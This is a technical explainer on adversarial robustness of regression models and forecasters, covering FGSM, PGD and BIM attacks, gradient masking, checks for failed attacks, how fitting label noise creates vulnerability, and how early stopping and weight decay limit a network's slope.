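Like a linear regressor, a network that fits a point exactly shows no damage from FGSM there, however steep the function is. The formula for the attack in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (Su, Bao and Zhang, 2026) covers this case by setting the change to the input to zero where the gradient of the loss is zero. In the one-unit network, a target of exactly 0.8 gives this result at every ε, even though moving each feature by 0.1 can shift the prediction by 0.5.

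An error of one millionth is enough to make the attack work again, because the sign function discards magnitude. But the direction of the attack then depends on whether that tiny error happens to be positive or negative. In the example, an upward push shifts the prediction by 0.5 and a downward push shifts it by only 0.3.

A large network with little regularisation may fit many training targets to the last digit the computer stores, while a heavily penalised one leaves visible errors. Where the error is exactly zero, the loss gradient is also zero, so on training inputs FGSM may fail against the first network, even though it is steeper, and succeed against the second. A comparison of penalty weights would then make regularisation look harmful. Measuring the attack curve on test data largely avoids this problem, because errors of exactly zero are rare there.

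A more thorough remedy is to attack the output instead of the loss. The attacker computes the gradient g of the output with respect to the input once, tries both x + ε × sign(g) and x − ε × sign(g), and keeps whichever gives the larger error. This requires one extra prediction, but it also finds the more harmful direction when curvature would have led FGSM to choose the other one.

A real attacker can't compute a forecast's error because the target lies in the future, and using the model's own forecast as the target would make the error zero at every input. The attacker would therefore need a method that doesn't use the error. Su and colleagues describe an earlier method that pushes the forecast itself up or down, with a separate classifier to predict the better direction. Someone evaluating a regressor on past data has the targets and can try both directions.

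### When a single step overshoots

FGSM tries only one of the changed inputs within the limit. An attacker could cause the error it finds, so an attack curve is a lower bound on the worst-case curve, which may be much higher. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, note that computing the exact worst case is usually intractable, so evaluators have to approximate it. Guaranteed upper bounds require different methods, known as robustness certificates.

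The gap can be large even with one feature. Let f(x) = sin(10x), with x = 0 and a target of −0.1. The prediction is 0, the error is 0.1 and the input gradient is 10, so FGSM moves x up by ε. At ε = 0.157, x reaches the first peak of the sine wave, where the prediction is 1 and the error is 1.1. At ε = 0.314, x passes the peak and reaches the point where the wave returns to zero, so the error is 0.1, the same as with no attack. Moving x down by 0.314 gives the same error, because the wave is also zero there.

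The true worst case at ε = 0.314 is still 1.1, since x = 0.157 is well within the limit. Worst-case error can never fall as ε grows, because a larger limit includes every change that a smaller one permits. If a measured curve falls, the attack has missed the worst case. One fix that takes little compute is to carry forward, for each input, the largest error found at any smaller ε. PGD avoids the problem more directly. With steps of 0.0314, it reaches the peak after five steps and then moves back and forth around it. The evaluation should use the worst input PGD visited, because the last one may lie slightly to one side of the peak.

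Overshooting can reverse the ranking of two regressors. Suppose a stronger penalty had produced the smoother function sin(5x) instead of sin(10x). At ε = 0.05, FGSM causes an error of about 0.35 on sin(5x) and 0.58 on sin(10x), correctly ranking the smoother function as less vulnerable. At ε = 0.314, the single step lands on the peak of sin(5x), where the error is 1.1, while the error on sin(10x) is 0.1. An experimenter who tested only at ε = 0.314 would conclude that the stronger penalty had made the regressor eleven times worse.

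### Gradient masking

In the sine example, the gradient points the right way but the step is too long. Gradient masking is a different failure, in which the gradient is useless to the attacker. Consider a regressor that rounds its input to the nearest 0.1 and multiplies the result by 3. It predicts 0.6 at x = 0.24 and 0.9 at x = 0.26, so a change of 0.02 in the input shifts the prediction by 0.3. But the function consists of flat steps, so its gradient is zero at both points and FGSM leaves the input unchanged.

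In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences for image classifiers from one conference and found that seven relied on effects of this kind. In some, an operation such as rounding destroyed the gradient. In others, randomness made it unreliable, or a very long chain of computation made it vanish or explode. For operations like rounding, the researchers ran the model normally but computed the gradient as if the operation had left its input unchanged. In the rounding example this gives a gradient of 3, so FGSM works again. With this and similar techniques, they defeated six of the seven defences completely and the other partially.

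Training on FGSM examples can produce a related failure. Goodfellow and colleagues found that such training cut a digit classifier's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, but they tested it with the same one-step attack they used in training. Later work found that networks trained this way can resist FGSM and still fail against PGD. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) attributes this to the fixed length of the single step, which leaves much of the region within the perturbation limit unexplored.

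A network trained with FGSM at only one ε can lower its training loss by making the function bend back where the single step lands, without making it any flatter on the way there. In the sine example, if training applies FGSM only at ε = 0.314, sin(10x) looks perfectly robust at x = 0 because the attacked error is no larger than the clean error. The training objective does not penalise the peak between x = 0 and the attacked input.

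Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, trained an image classifier from scratch on FGSM examples that changed each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range. By the end of training, it had almost no accuracy under PGD. When they instead started from an already robust network and trained it further with FGSM at 8/255, it performed similarly to one trained with PGD. Its accuracy under PGD collapsed only at 16/255.

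These results come from classifiers, but the mechanism does not depend on categories, so a regressor trained on FGSM examples needs a PGD test as well. Weight decay is less likely to cause this problem because its penalty does not involve the attack, so training does not optimise against FGSM specifically. A weight-decayed regressor can still have peaks in its loss that a single step misses.

### What attacks on regressors have found

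Mode and Hoque (2020), in *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning for Multivariate Time Series Regression*, compared a one-step attack with an iterative one on three kinds of network: a convolutional network (CNN), which detects local patterns, and an LSTM and a GRU, which process a series one time point at a time. The networks forecast a household's hourly power use and Google's share price. The iterative attack was the basic iterative method (BIM), which works like PGD but starts from the original input instead of a random point nearby. Both attacks had a limit of ε = 0.2, and BIM took 200 steps of 0.001. The table gives the increase in RMSE over its value on clean inputs.

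| Data | Network | FGSM | BIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household power | CNN | 19.9% | 25.9% |
| Household power | LSTM | 12.3% | 22.9% |
| Household power | GRU | 11.0% | 21.7% |
| Google share price | CNN | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Google share price | LSTM | 12.9% | 27.2% |
| Google share price | GRU | 13.1% | 28.9% |

BIM caused between 1.3 and 2.2 times as much extra error as FGSM. The CNN's forecast for one hour fell from 2.10 kW to 1.36 kW under FGSM and to 0.37 kW under BIM. Mode and Hoque also varied ε for the LSTM on the power data and the GRU on the share price. At larger values of ε, the error rose little further under FGSM but kept rising under BIM. Overshooting by FGSM would produce this pattern.

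A more recent experiment compares FGSM and BIM at three attack strengths. In *INTARG*, Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026) attacked CNNs that forecast electricity use one step ahead from inputs scaled from 0 to 1. Their comparison attack follows *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (2024), which used FGSM and BIM against LSTM forecasters. On the household data, the FGSM version gave an RMSE of 0.117, 0.174 and 0.237 at ε = 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, while the BIM version gave 0.129, 0.203 and 0.287. The gap between them grew from 0.012 at the lowest strength to 0.050 at the highest. On data from 25 houses in Texas, it grew from 0.002 to 0.016.

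The evidence is less uniform for their own method, which attacks only selected moments. The gap between FGSM and BIM widened on the Texas data but shrank on the household data, from 0.027 to 0.013. The selective method also shows why clean error should be reported alongside attacked error. With FGSM at ε = 0.05, its RMSE on the household data was 0.253, more than double the comparison attack's 0.117. But it picks moments when the forecaster's prediction interval is unusually wide, and forecasts at such moments tend to be worse even without an attack. Tripling ε raised its RMSE by only 0.044, compared with 0.120 for the other attack. Much of the error may therefore have been present before the attack, but the results tables don't give the clean RMSE for the selected moments, which is needed to check this.

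Zhao and Bagchi compared the perturbations that FGSM and seven-step PGD produce for image classifiers, at limits from 2/255 to 32/255. As the limit rose, the two attacks changed the image in increasingly different directions, and FGSM achieved a smaller share of PGD's loss. This agrees with most of the regression results and with the first-order formula, which becomes less accurate as ε grows.

Iterative attacks can also be weaker than FGSM, usually because of their settings. Su and colleagues attacked four modern forecasters on three data sets, changing each input value by up to 10%. On the electricity transformer data, FGSM raised the mean squared error by an average of 6.1%, BIM by 6.3% and PGD by only 4.6%. PGD started from a random point and took ten steps, each a tenth of the limit, which is too few to cross the whole allowed range. If the function were linear, input values that started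 on the side opposite the attack's direction would end up, on average, halfway to the limit. The average change over all input values would then be three quarters of the full FGSM step, and PGD's 4.6% is almost exactly three quarters of FGSM's 6.1%.

*On the Susceptibility and Robustness of Time Series Models* (2023) also reports a model whose error rose less under PGD than under FGSM and BIM, with an RMSE of 0.07 rather than 0.09. The number of PGD steps times the step size should be at least 2ε, so that the attack can cross the full range of allowed perturbations.

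Su and colleagues also required an attacker to make the same change to a time step in every input window that contains it. They adapted the standard attacks by choosing at random among the conflicting changes from different windows, which weakened those attacks. Their own attack adds up the gradients from all the windows. On one forecaster of electricity consumption, FGSM raised the squared error from 0.154 to 0.168, while their attack raised it to 0.240 under the same limit. Some of that difference comes from the random choice and some from their attack taking more steps, but anyone relying on FGSM alone would have estimated the damage at less than a sixth of what was possible.

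*Analysis of the vulnerability of machine learning regression models to adversarial attacks* reports an FGSM attack on the linear 5G model, using data from a simulation of central Boston. The attack aimed to raise the predicted path loss. It increased the mean squared error from 38.51 to 51.40, which raised the RMSE from about 6.2 to 7.2 decibels. R², the share of the variation in path loss that the model explains, fell from 0.80 to 0.72. The paper gives the attack strength ε as 1⁻¹⁰, presumably meaning 10⁻¹⁰, and reports no scaling of the features. The features include distance in metres, received power in watts and arrival time in seconds, and the last two take tiny values in such a network. The same ε can therefore be negligible for one feature and substantial for another, so the result can't be compared with that of an attack on a forecaster at ε = 0.1 on scaled data.

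None of these experiments varied a penalty weight, so they are not evidence that regularisation flattens the curve. They do help in choosing an attack for comparing models trained with different penalty weights.

### Checking a flat curve

If a heavily regularised network has a flat FGSM curve, the function may be smooth or the attack may have failed. Athalye and colleagues list five signs of a failed attack: one-step attacks beat iterative ones, attacks without access to the gradient beat those with it, random search succeeds where gradient attacks fail, attacks with no limit on the size of the input change don't always succeed, and raising that limit doesn't increase the damage. They devised the list for classifiers, but each sign has a counterpart in regression.

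The most important check is to run PGD with enough small steps and several random starting points, and keep the largest error found for each input. If more steps or restarts keep raising the error, the attack has not converged. The candidates should always include the unchanged input. In Su and colleagues' experiments, PGD lowered one traffic forecaster's squared error from 0.694 to 0.688, which could not have happened if the unchanged inputs had been included.

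Random noise provides a baseline for FGSM. If each feature moves by +ε or −ε at random, the effects mostly cancel, as Goodfellow and colleagues observed. To first order, the typical shift in the prediction is ε‖g‖₂, compared with ε‖g‖₁ for FGSM. With 10,000 equally important features, FGSM should shift the prediction a hundred times as far. If it does no better than noise on such a regressor, something is wrong with the gradients. Beating noise does not show that the gradients are right, because harmful inputs can be too rare for random search to find. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure.

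When there are only a few features, an evaluator can try every combination of full steps up and down instead of searching at random. Ten features give 1,024 combinations. One of these is the FGSM input, so the worst result is at least as damaging as FGSM's, although the most damaging input may change some features by less than a full step, as in the sine example.

Transferred attacks use the gradients of one model to attack another. To compare penalty weights, one can create attacks on the unpenalised regressor and run them on the penalised one, and vice versa. If a transferred attack raises the error more than an attack made with the regressor's own gradients, those gradients are misleading or the steps are too long. In Mode and Hoque's results on share price data, FGSM inputs made for the CNN raised the LSTM's RMSE by 16.9%, while FGSM applied directly to the LSTM raised it by only 12.9%.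 With BIM, the direct attack was stronger, raising RMSE by 27.2% compared with 24.1% for the transferred attack. Surviving a transferred attack is weak evidence of robustness, because the attack's success depends on how similar the two models are. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) describes an image defence that scored 75% accuracy in its original evaluation and under 10% against a stronger attack.

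Raising ε far beyond any realistic value can also show whether the attack works. A classifier should then fail on every input, but a regressor needs a different standard. Once ε covers the full range of every feature, an attacker can turn any test input into any other. The largest error an attacker can cause on an input is therefore at least the error from replacing it with the test input whose prediction is furthest from the original target. This minimum is easy to compute without an attack. If PGD doesn't reach it, the curve is flat because the attack failed.

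*Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) reports the whole set of checks for an image classifier. Accuracy was 76.31% under one step of PGD, 43.65% under twenty steps, and 59.17% under a transferred attack. Raising the perturbation limit from 8/255 to 16/255, 32/255 and 64/255 reduced accuracy to 10.70%, 0.49% and 0%. Trying 100 random changes on each input that had survived PGD produced no further errors.

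Clean results like these do not prove that the gradients are reliable. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) presents a classifier defence that adds random noise inside the network and shows none of the five signs, but still failed when the attacker averaged the gradient over many draws of the noise. A regressor that keeps dropout on during prediction is random in the same way, so its attack curve can't be trusted unless the attack also averages the gradient.

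## Fitting the noise less closely

Training targets usually contain noise, such as measurement error or the effect of something the features don't record. A regressor that passes through every noisy target must bend sharply between neighbouring points, and an attacker can exploit those bends. A penalty on steep functions keeps the regressor from fitting part of the noise. In the ridge example, the model overfitted the noise through 100 irrelevant features, but a flexible regressor can overfit even with a single, fully relevant feature.

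### The slope that noise forces

Suppose two training inputs lie a distance h apart and the noise in their targets differs by Δ. Any function that passes through both targets, whether a spline or a network of any size, must change by Δ between the inputs, on top of any change in the true function. Its slope is therefore about Δ/h somewhere between them.

With 100 evenly spaced inputs on the interval from 0 to 1 and normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.1, the gaps are about 0.01 wide and the noise in two neighbouring targets differs by 0.11 on average. The typical forced slope is therefore about 11, even if the true slope is 1, and the steepest of the 99 gaps usually forces a slope of nearly 40. With 1,000 inputs, the typical forced slope rises to about 113, because the gaps are ten times narrower but the noise is equally large.

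Small training errors are enough to avoid most of this. If the regressor may miss each target by 0.05, half a standard deviation of the noise, two neighbouring predictions can be 0.1 closer together than their targets. The slope forced by a typical gap then falls from 11 to little more than 1. Removing such small misses would lower the squared error only slightly. Reducing a miss from 0.15 to 0.10 lowers it by 0.0125, but reducing one from 0.05 to zero lowers it by only 0.0025. A penalty on steepness therefore removes this last part of the fit first.

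The forced slope overstates the damage from larger attacks, because the function must soon turn back towards the next target. With a slope of 40 and ε = 0.05, the Lipschitz bound allows the prediction to shift by 2. But only about ten training points lie within 0.05 of a given input, and the largest of their noise values is typically 0.19. If the regressor runs straight from target to target, an attack shifts the prediction by roughly that much. The number of training points within reach and the noise in their targets therefore matter more than the steepest slope.

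### The price of interpolation

Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, worked out how well any method can do under attack when the true function is smooth but has no known formula. The inputs fill a d-dimensional unit cube fairly evenly, and the noise has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. They measure attacked risk against the true, noiseless value at the original input. A parameter β describes the smoothness of the true function: at β = 1 its slope is bounded, and at β = 2 its slope also changes at a bounded rate. With n training examples and β of at least 1, the best attainable attacked risk for the hardest such function is of order

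ε² + n^(−2β/(2β + d))

The first term is the error that even the true function has under attack, and the second is the ordinary error from learning from n noisy examples. Both omit constant factors. For β = 1, one feature and 1,000 examples, the second term is 0.01, so attacks begin to matter at an ε of around 0.1. Peng and Yang achieve the best rate by fitting separate polynomials in small cells, and they have to adjust the amount of smoothing once the attack is strong. The best ridge penalty depended on the attack in the same way.

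Their 2026 paper asks what happens if the regressor must also fit its training data. A regressor δ-interpolates if it misses no training target by more than δ, so δ = 0 means an exact fit. Peng and Yang prove that the best attainable attacked risk then gains a third term:

the average, over new inputs x, of the expected largest value of (|noise| − δ)² among training points within ε of x

Noise values smaller than δ count as zero. To see why no δ-interpolator can avoid this term, suppose the true function is zero everywhere, so that the targets are pure noise. The size of the prediction at each training point must then be at least |noise| − δ. The attacker only has to move the new input onto the training point within reach that has the largest noise. This argument uses only how closely the regressor fits the targets, so a better architecture can't remove the term.

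The number of training points within reach is of order nε^d. If δ is at most a fixed multiple of the noise's standard deviation, the extra term behaves as follows:

- When nε^d is far below 1, the term is of order nε^d, roughly the chance that any training point is within reach.
- Once nε^d is about 1, the term stops shrinking as n grows.
- When nε^d exceeds a multiple of log n, the term grows like log(nε^d). A regressor that always predicts zero eventually does better, because its attacked risk stays bounded.

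The extra term becomes harmless when the tolerance δ is a large enough multiple of √(log n), which allows a very loose fit. Among 1,000 normal noise values, the largest is typically about 3.4 standard deviations, so a regressor that followed the true function and ignored the noise would usually stay within that tolerance. For tolerances that grow more slowly than √(log n), Peng and Yang show that the extra term shrinks more slowly than any power of n, unless the attack is too small to reach the nearest training points.

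### Accurate on clean inputs, fragile under attack

Without an attack, the third term disappears, and an exact interpolator can learn as fast as any other method. It can follow a good smooth estimate almost everywhere and differ from it only in narrow spikes at the training points, where new inputs rarely land.

In the example with 100 inputs, suppose the true function is flat and the regressor matches it exactly except for a triangular spike at each training point. Each spike reaches up or down to the noisy target and extends 0.0001 to either side. The spikes cover 2% of the interval and raise the clean risk from zero to only about 0.00007. An attacker with ε = 0.01 can reach two spikes from almost any input and choose the larger, so the attacked risk is about 0.016, more than 200 times the clean risk.

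FGSM would find almost none of this, because the gradient between the spikes is zero. Only an attack that searches the whole range of allowed perturbations will reliably find the spikes.

More data makes such a regressor more vulnerable to attack. With 1,000 training points, about 20 spikes lie within 0.01 of each input, and the attacked risk rises to about 0.05. Peng and Yang call this the curse of sample size. Adding features has the opposite effect because it spreads out the training points. In d dimensions, n points lie roughly n^(−1/d) apart, which for 1,000 points is 0.001 in one dimension, 0.03 in two and 0.37 in seven.

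### Simulations and a data set of cars

Peng and Yang simulated three smooth functions of one feature between −2 and 2, with noise of variance 0.5 and 80, 150 or 300 training points. They compared six regressors, including local polynomial regression, which fits a polynomial to the points around each input and does not interpolate. Two others adjusted that fit to come within a tolerance δ of every training target, and the other three interpolated exactly. The attack searched a fine grid around each of 100 test inputs, so it did not depend on gradients. The table gives the median squared error over 100 repetitions for the function x³ − x with 80 training points.

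| Regressor | Clean | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| Same, within 0.91 of every target | 0.072 | 0.203 |
| Same, within 0.3 of every target | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Local polynomial with a kernel that forces an exact fit | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.534 | 0.959 |
| Two-layer network with the smallest weights that fit exactly | 0.823 | 2.639 |

The first three rows isolate the effect of fitting noise. These regressors differ only at the training points and have the same clean error, but under attack, the error of the tightest fit is three times that of the loosest. On average, only two training points were within the attacker's reach.

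The network has the highest error in both columns, although its attacked error varied widely between repetitions. It was trained to fit every target with the smallest possible sum of squared weights, which is roughly what weight decay would give as λ approaches zero. The network still had to fit the noise, so keeping its weights small did not prevent high error.

The simulations also show the curse of sample size. For x + cos(3x) at ε = 0.1, going from 80 to 300 training points reduced the error of local polynomial regression under attack from 0.191 to 0.121, but increased the error of the version that fits the training data exactly from 1.233 to 2.246.

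For a test on real data, Peng and Yang used Auto MPG, which records the fuel economy and other features of 392 cars. They trained a network with hidden layers of 512, 256 and 128 units on 300 cars, tested it on the other 92, and repeated this for 100 random splits. With weight and horsepower as the only predictors, both scaled to the range 0 to 1, the median clean error rose by 14%, from 0.595 to 0.681, between epochs (passes through the training data) 30 and 1,000. The error under ℓ∞ attacks of 0.1 more than doubled, from 1.313 to 3.042. With all seven predictors, both errors were lower and the attacked error grew less relative to the clean error, as the theory predicts for more spread-out data.

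The car experiment is weaker evidence about noise than the simulations. Training changes a network in many ways, so it may become steeper for reasons other than noise. Part of the error under attack also reflects correct behaviour, because a car's weight does affect its fuel economy. But a correct response should not double between epoch 30 and epoch 1,000, so the increase is still informative.

### Noise in high dimensions

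With hundreds of features, training points are usually too far apart for a small attack to reach even one of them. In *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, Paleka and Sanyal (2022) prove that, given enough data, any classifier that fits randomly mislabelled examples is vulnerable on at least a quarter of inputs. For images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels and changes of up to 0.2 per pixel, this guarantee requires about 10^784 examples. Yet in experiments with only 50,000 examples, label noise still makes classifiers much more vulnerable. Paleka and Sanyal conclude that the explanation must involve the particular functions that training tends to find, since in high dimensions a classifier can in principle fit very many noisy labels and remain robust.

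Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, show how fitting noise can make linear regression sensitive to small input changes. They study the minimum-norm interpolator, the shortest weight vector that fits every target, in settings where its clean risk falls to zero as data accumulate even though it fits all the noise. Its risk under an ℓ2 attack of any fixed size grows without limit.

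An example shows how both can be true. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples with noise of standard deviation 0.1, and the inputs have a few useful features and 100,000 irrelevant ones, each with a variance of 0.00001. Each example's irrelevant features form a vector of length about 1, nearly at right angles to the vector of every other example. The interpolator fits the noise in an example by adding a small multiple of that example's vector to its weights. A new input is nearly at right angles to all these vectors, so the fitted noise adds only about 0.0001 to the clean risk. But the 1,000 contributions give the weight vector a length of about 3.2. An attacker who moves the input by 0.1 in the direction of the weight vector shifts the prediction by 0.32, and the squared error from that shift alone is a thousand times the clean risk.

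Without noise in the targets, the interpolator can't be longer than the true weights, so the harm that Donhauser and colleagues found stays limited.

In this example, ridge with λ = 0.009 shrinks the part of the weights that comes from noise to a tenth of its size, while a useful feature with a variance of 1 loses less than 1% of its weight. This is possible because the useful features have much larger variances than the irrelevant ones. Hao and Zhang prove that when the variances and the true weights decline gradually instead, any λ that keeps the attacked risk bounded makes the clean risk arbitrarily many times larger than the interpolator's as data accumulate. They also prove that interpolation makes the attacked risk grow without limit in very wide two-layer networks whose weights barely move from their starting values, where the network is nearly linear in its weights.

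### Can a larger model fit the noise smoothly?

A well-known theorem seems to offer another way out, which is to use a bigger network. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider models with p parameters trained on n examples with d features. Suppose a model's average squared training error is below the variance of the noise by some fixed margin, so that it has fitted part of the noise. With high probability, its Lipschitz constant under ℓ2 is then at least of order

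√(nd/p)

leaving out logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the margin and the noise. A model with about as many parameters as examples must therefore have a Lipschitz constant of order √d, which is 28 for images of 784 pixels. Only with about nd parameters does the bound fall to a constant. For 60,000 such images, that is 47 million parameters.

The proof uses a property of high-dimensional data called isoperimetry, which means that a function with a small Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value on almost all typical inputs. The probability that a function with Lipschitz constant L matches random noise at n points is around exp(−nd/L²), which is very small when L is small. A model class therefore needs an enormous number of different functions for one to match by chance, and the number it contains grows exponentially with p. The theorem assumes that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry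 and that the weights are not astronomically large. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) relaxes several of the conditions, including the requirement that the samples be independent.

Bubeck and Sellke prove a lower bound on steepness, which shows that a small model can't fit noise smoothly. The bound doesn't guarantee that a large model will, or that a smooth interpolator predicts well. To show that about nd parameters can be enough for a smooth fit, they place a smooth bump on each training point, tall enough to reach the target, and let the function be zero elsewhere. Almost all new inputs on a high-dimensional sphere fall outside every bump, so this regressor predicts zero for them, even though it fits the training data perfectly and has a small Lipschitz constant.

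They call their comparison of the theorem with experiments on robust image classifiers highly speculative. They take the effective dimension of handwritten digits to be between 15 and 150, and predict that robust models need 1 to 10 million parameters. Mądry and colleagues' classifiers became robust at between 0.2 and 3 million parameters.

The number of dimensions also determines whether a larger model can help. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) prove in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* that any function that fits below the noise level has a Lipschitz constant of at least order n^(1/d), however many parameters it has. This extends Δ/h to d dimensions, where neighbouring points are typically n^(−1/d) apart. For 60,000 examples, n^(1/d) is 39 with three features and 1.01 with 784, so when there are few features and plenty of data, no network is large enough to fit the noise smoothly.

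Peng and Yang's result is therefore compatible with the law of robustness. They fix the number of features and let the data grow, which eventually puts training points within the attacker's reach, and a larger model can't help then. The law of robustness is most informative for high-dimensional data, where smooth interpolation is possible but requires many parameters. Hao and Zhang present their result as disproving the conjecture that extra parameters make benign interpolators robust. Bubeck and Sellke proved something weaker than that conjecture, and they call the relation between fitting, smoothness and robustness on new data an open problem.

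*Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) takes up that problem and shows why smoothness measured on training data can mislead. Suppose a regressor with a Lipschitz constant of 1 fits every training target exactly, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. An ℓ2 attack of size 0.05 can raise its mean squared error on the training data to at most 0.05² = 0.0025. On new data, its mean squared error against noisy targets is at least 0.1² = 0.01 even without an attack, because no regressor can predict the noise.

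All these bounds apply only to models that fit part of the noise. Wu and colleagues suggest that very large data sets may require training on fewer examples or adding features to spread the points out. A penalty that keeps the training error at or above the noise level also avoids the bounds, without discarding data. For classification, *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) constructs a case in which a model that doesn't fit the noisy labels is both accurate and robust, while every model with zero training error is vulnerable.

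### Stopping early

Stopping training early can also leave noise unfitted, even without a penalty term. Gradient descent from small initial weights tends to learn strong patterns first and often takes much longer to fit the noise in individual examples.

For linear regression, the resemblance to ridge can be stated precisely. When the features are rotated into uncorrelated directions, ridge multiplies the least-squares weight in each direction by s/(s + λ), where s is the variance of the data along that direction. Gradient descent from zero on half the average squared error, with very small steps, multiplies the same weight by 1 − exp(−ts), where t is the learning rate times the number of steps. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, match the two methods by setting λ = 1/t.

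At λ = 0.1 and t = 10, ridge keeps 91% of the weight in a direction with a variance of 1, and early stopping keeps over 99.9%. In a direction with a variance of 0.01, ridge keeps 9% and early stopping 10%. Fitting the same amount of noise takes a weight ten times larger in the second direction, so both methods remove most of the noise that would make the regressor steep. Ali and colleagues prove that, when t = 1/λ, the expected squared error in the weights under early stopping is at most 1.69 times that of ridge.

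Early stopping helps against attacks even when the learned weights contain no noise. Scetbon and Dohmatob (2023), in *Robust Linear Regression*, assume unlimited data, so label noise doesn't affect what the regressor learns. They show that, for ℓ2 attacks of any size, stopping at the right time brings the risk under attack within a factor of 1.69 of the lowest a linear regressor can achieve, while training to convergence can be arbitrarily worse.

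The guarantee fails for some other attacks. Suppose two uncorrelated features, each with a variance of 1, have true weights of 0.1 and 1, and the attacker can move them anywhere within an ellipse with half-widths of 10 for the first and 0.1 for the second. A regressor that drops the first feature has an attacked risk of about 0.04. Gradient descent from zero raises both weights in the same proportion, so it never drops the first feature while keeping the second, and its lowest attacked risk is about 0.9. Scetbon and Dohmatob solve this by giving each feature its own learning rate, adapted to the attack.

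Stopping training early acts like a penalty, so it can distort comparisons between values of λ. A network trained with λ = 0 for only 30 epochs is already regularised, so adding weight decay may seem to achieve little. After 1,000 epochs, the same change could have a large effect. Experimenters should therefore report training error alongside the attack curves, ideally with an estimate of the noise level.

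Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping once the training error reaches the noise level could avoid the need for very large models. The noise level is rarely known, and people usually stop when the error on held-out clean data is lowest. In Peng and Yang's car experiment with two features, the median clean error was lowest at epoch 30, but the median attacked error was lowest at epoch 20. If attacks are a concern, it is better to choose the stopping point by attacked error on held-out data, measured at the expected attack strength.

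## How weight decay limits the slope of a neural network

A penalty discourages a regressor from fitting noise in its targets only if the penalty is larger for steep functions than for smooth ones. In ridge regression it clearly is, because the weights are the slopes. In a neural network, the slopes come from products of weights in different layers, while weight decay penalises the square of each weight separately. A network can have large weights and gentle slopes, but it can't be steep anywhere if all its weights are small enough.

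### A bound from the sum of squared weights

In a network with L layers, each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and adds biases. Every layer except the last then applies ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. When two slightly different inputs pass through the network, only the weight matrices can increase the Euclidean distance between them. The biases shift both by the same amount, which leaves the distance unchanged, and ReLU never increases it because ReLU is 1-Lipschitz. The largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector is called its spectral norm. The Lipschitz constant K of the whole network under ℓ2 is therefore at most the product of the layers' spectral norms. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) compares this bound with measured slopes.

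The square of a matrix's spectral norm is never larger than the sum of its squared entries, which is what weight decay penalises. So K² is at most the product of the layers' sums of squared weights. If these sums add up to S, their product is largest when every layer has an equal share, S/L. This gives

K ≤ (S/L)^(L/2)

For a network with three layers and S = 12, the bound is 4^1.5 = 8. Halving S to 6 lowers it to 2^1.5, or about 2.83. In a network with ten layers, halving S would divide the bound by 32.

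The penalty weight λ also limits S. If the penalty excludes biases, a network with all its weights at zero can predict the average target through its output bias. Its average squared error is then the variance V of the targets and its penalty is zero, so its objective is V. If training ends with an objective below V, (λ/2) × S must also be below V, so S is below 2V/λ. With three layers and targets of variance 1, K is then at most 544 for λ = 0.01 and at most 17 for λ = 0.1.

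These bounds are for ℓ2 attacks. An ℓ∞ attack of size ε on d inputs can have a Euclidean length of up to ε√d, so it can shift the prediction by at most Kε√d. With 100 inputs and ε = 0.01, the three-layer network's prediction can shift by at most 0.8 when S = 12, or 0.28 when S = 6.

### How loose the bound is

A regressor with 100 inputs, 1,000 hidden units and one output might start with random weights whose variance is 1/100 in the first layer and 1/1,000 in the second. The squared weights then add up to about 1,001, so the bound on K is about 500. The first layer accounts for about 1,000 of that total, and using each layer's actual sum instead of an equal split lowers the bound to about 32.

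Multiplying the layers' spectral norms gives a much smaller bound on K. *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (Abduweili and Liu, 2024) uses a standard approximation for the spectral norm of a large random matrix, which is the standard deviation of the entries times the sum of the square roots of the two dimensions. The first layer's norm is then 0.1 × (√1,000 + √100), or about 4.2, and the second layer's is about 1, so K is at most about 4.2. The input gradient at a typical input is shorter still, about 0.7, because ReLU switches off half the hidden units and the second layer does not line up with the direction that the first layer stretches most.

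The gap between the product bound and the network's actual steepest slope grows with depth, since each layer contributes another loose factor. For ResNet50, an image classifier with 50 layers, Khromov and Singh found that the product bound was about 40 orders of magnitude above the largest slope they measured at training images. In a toy problem with two inputs, the product bound was 389, while the steepest slope was 144 among a million sampled points and 136 among the training points.

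Weight decay itself narrows the gap between the bound and the network's steepest slope. Take the regressor 0.1 × max(0, 10x₁) + 10 × max(0, 0.1x₂). Its squared weights add up to about 200, so the bound is about 100. But the function equals max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂), whose steepest slope is √2. Writing it with four weights of 1 lowers the sum to 4 and the bound to 2, so weight decay favours that version. In general, a ReLU network that minimises the penalised objective has the same sum of squared weights in every layer. Otherwise, scaling one layer up and another down would lower the penalty without changing any prediction.

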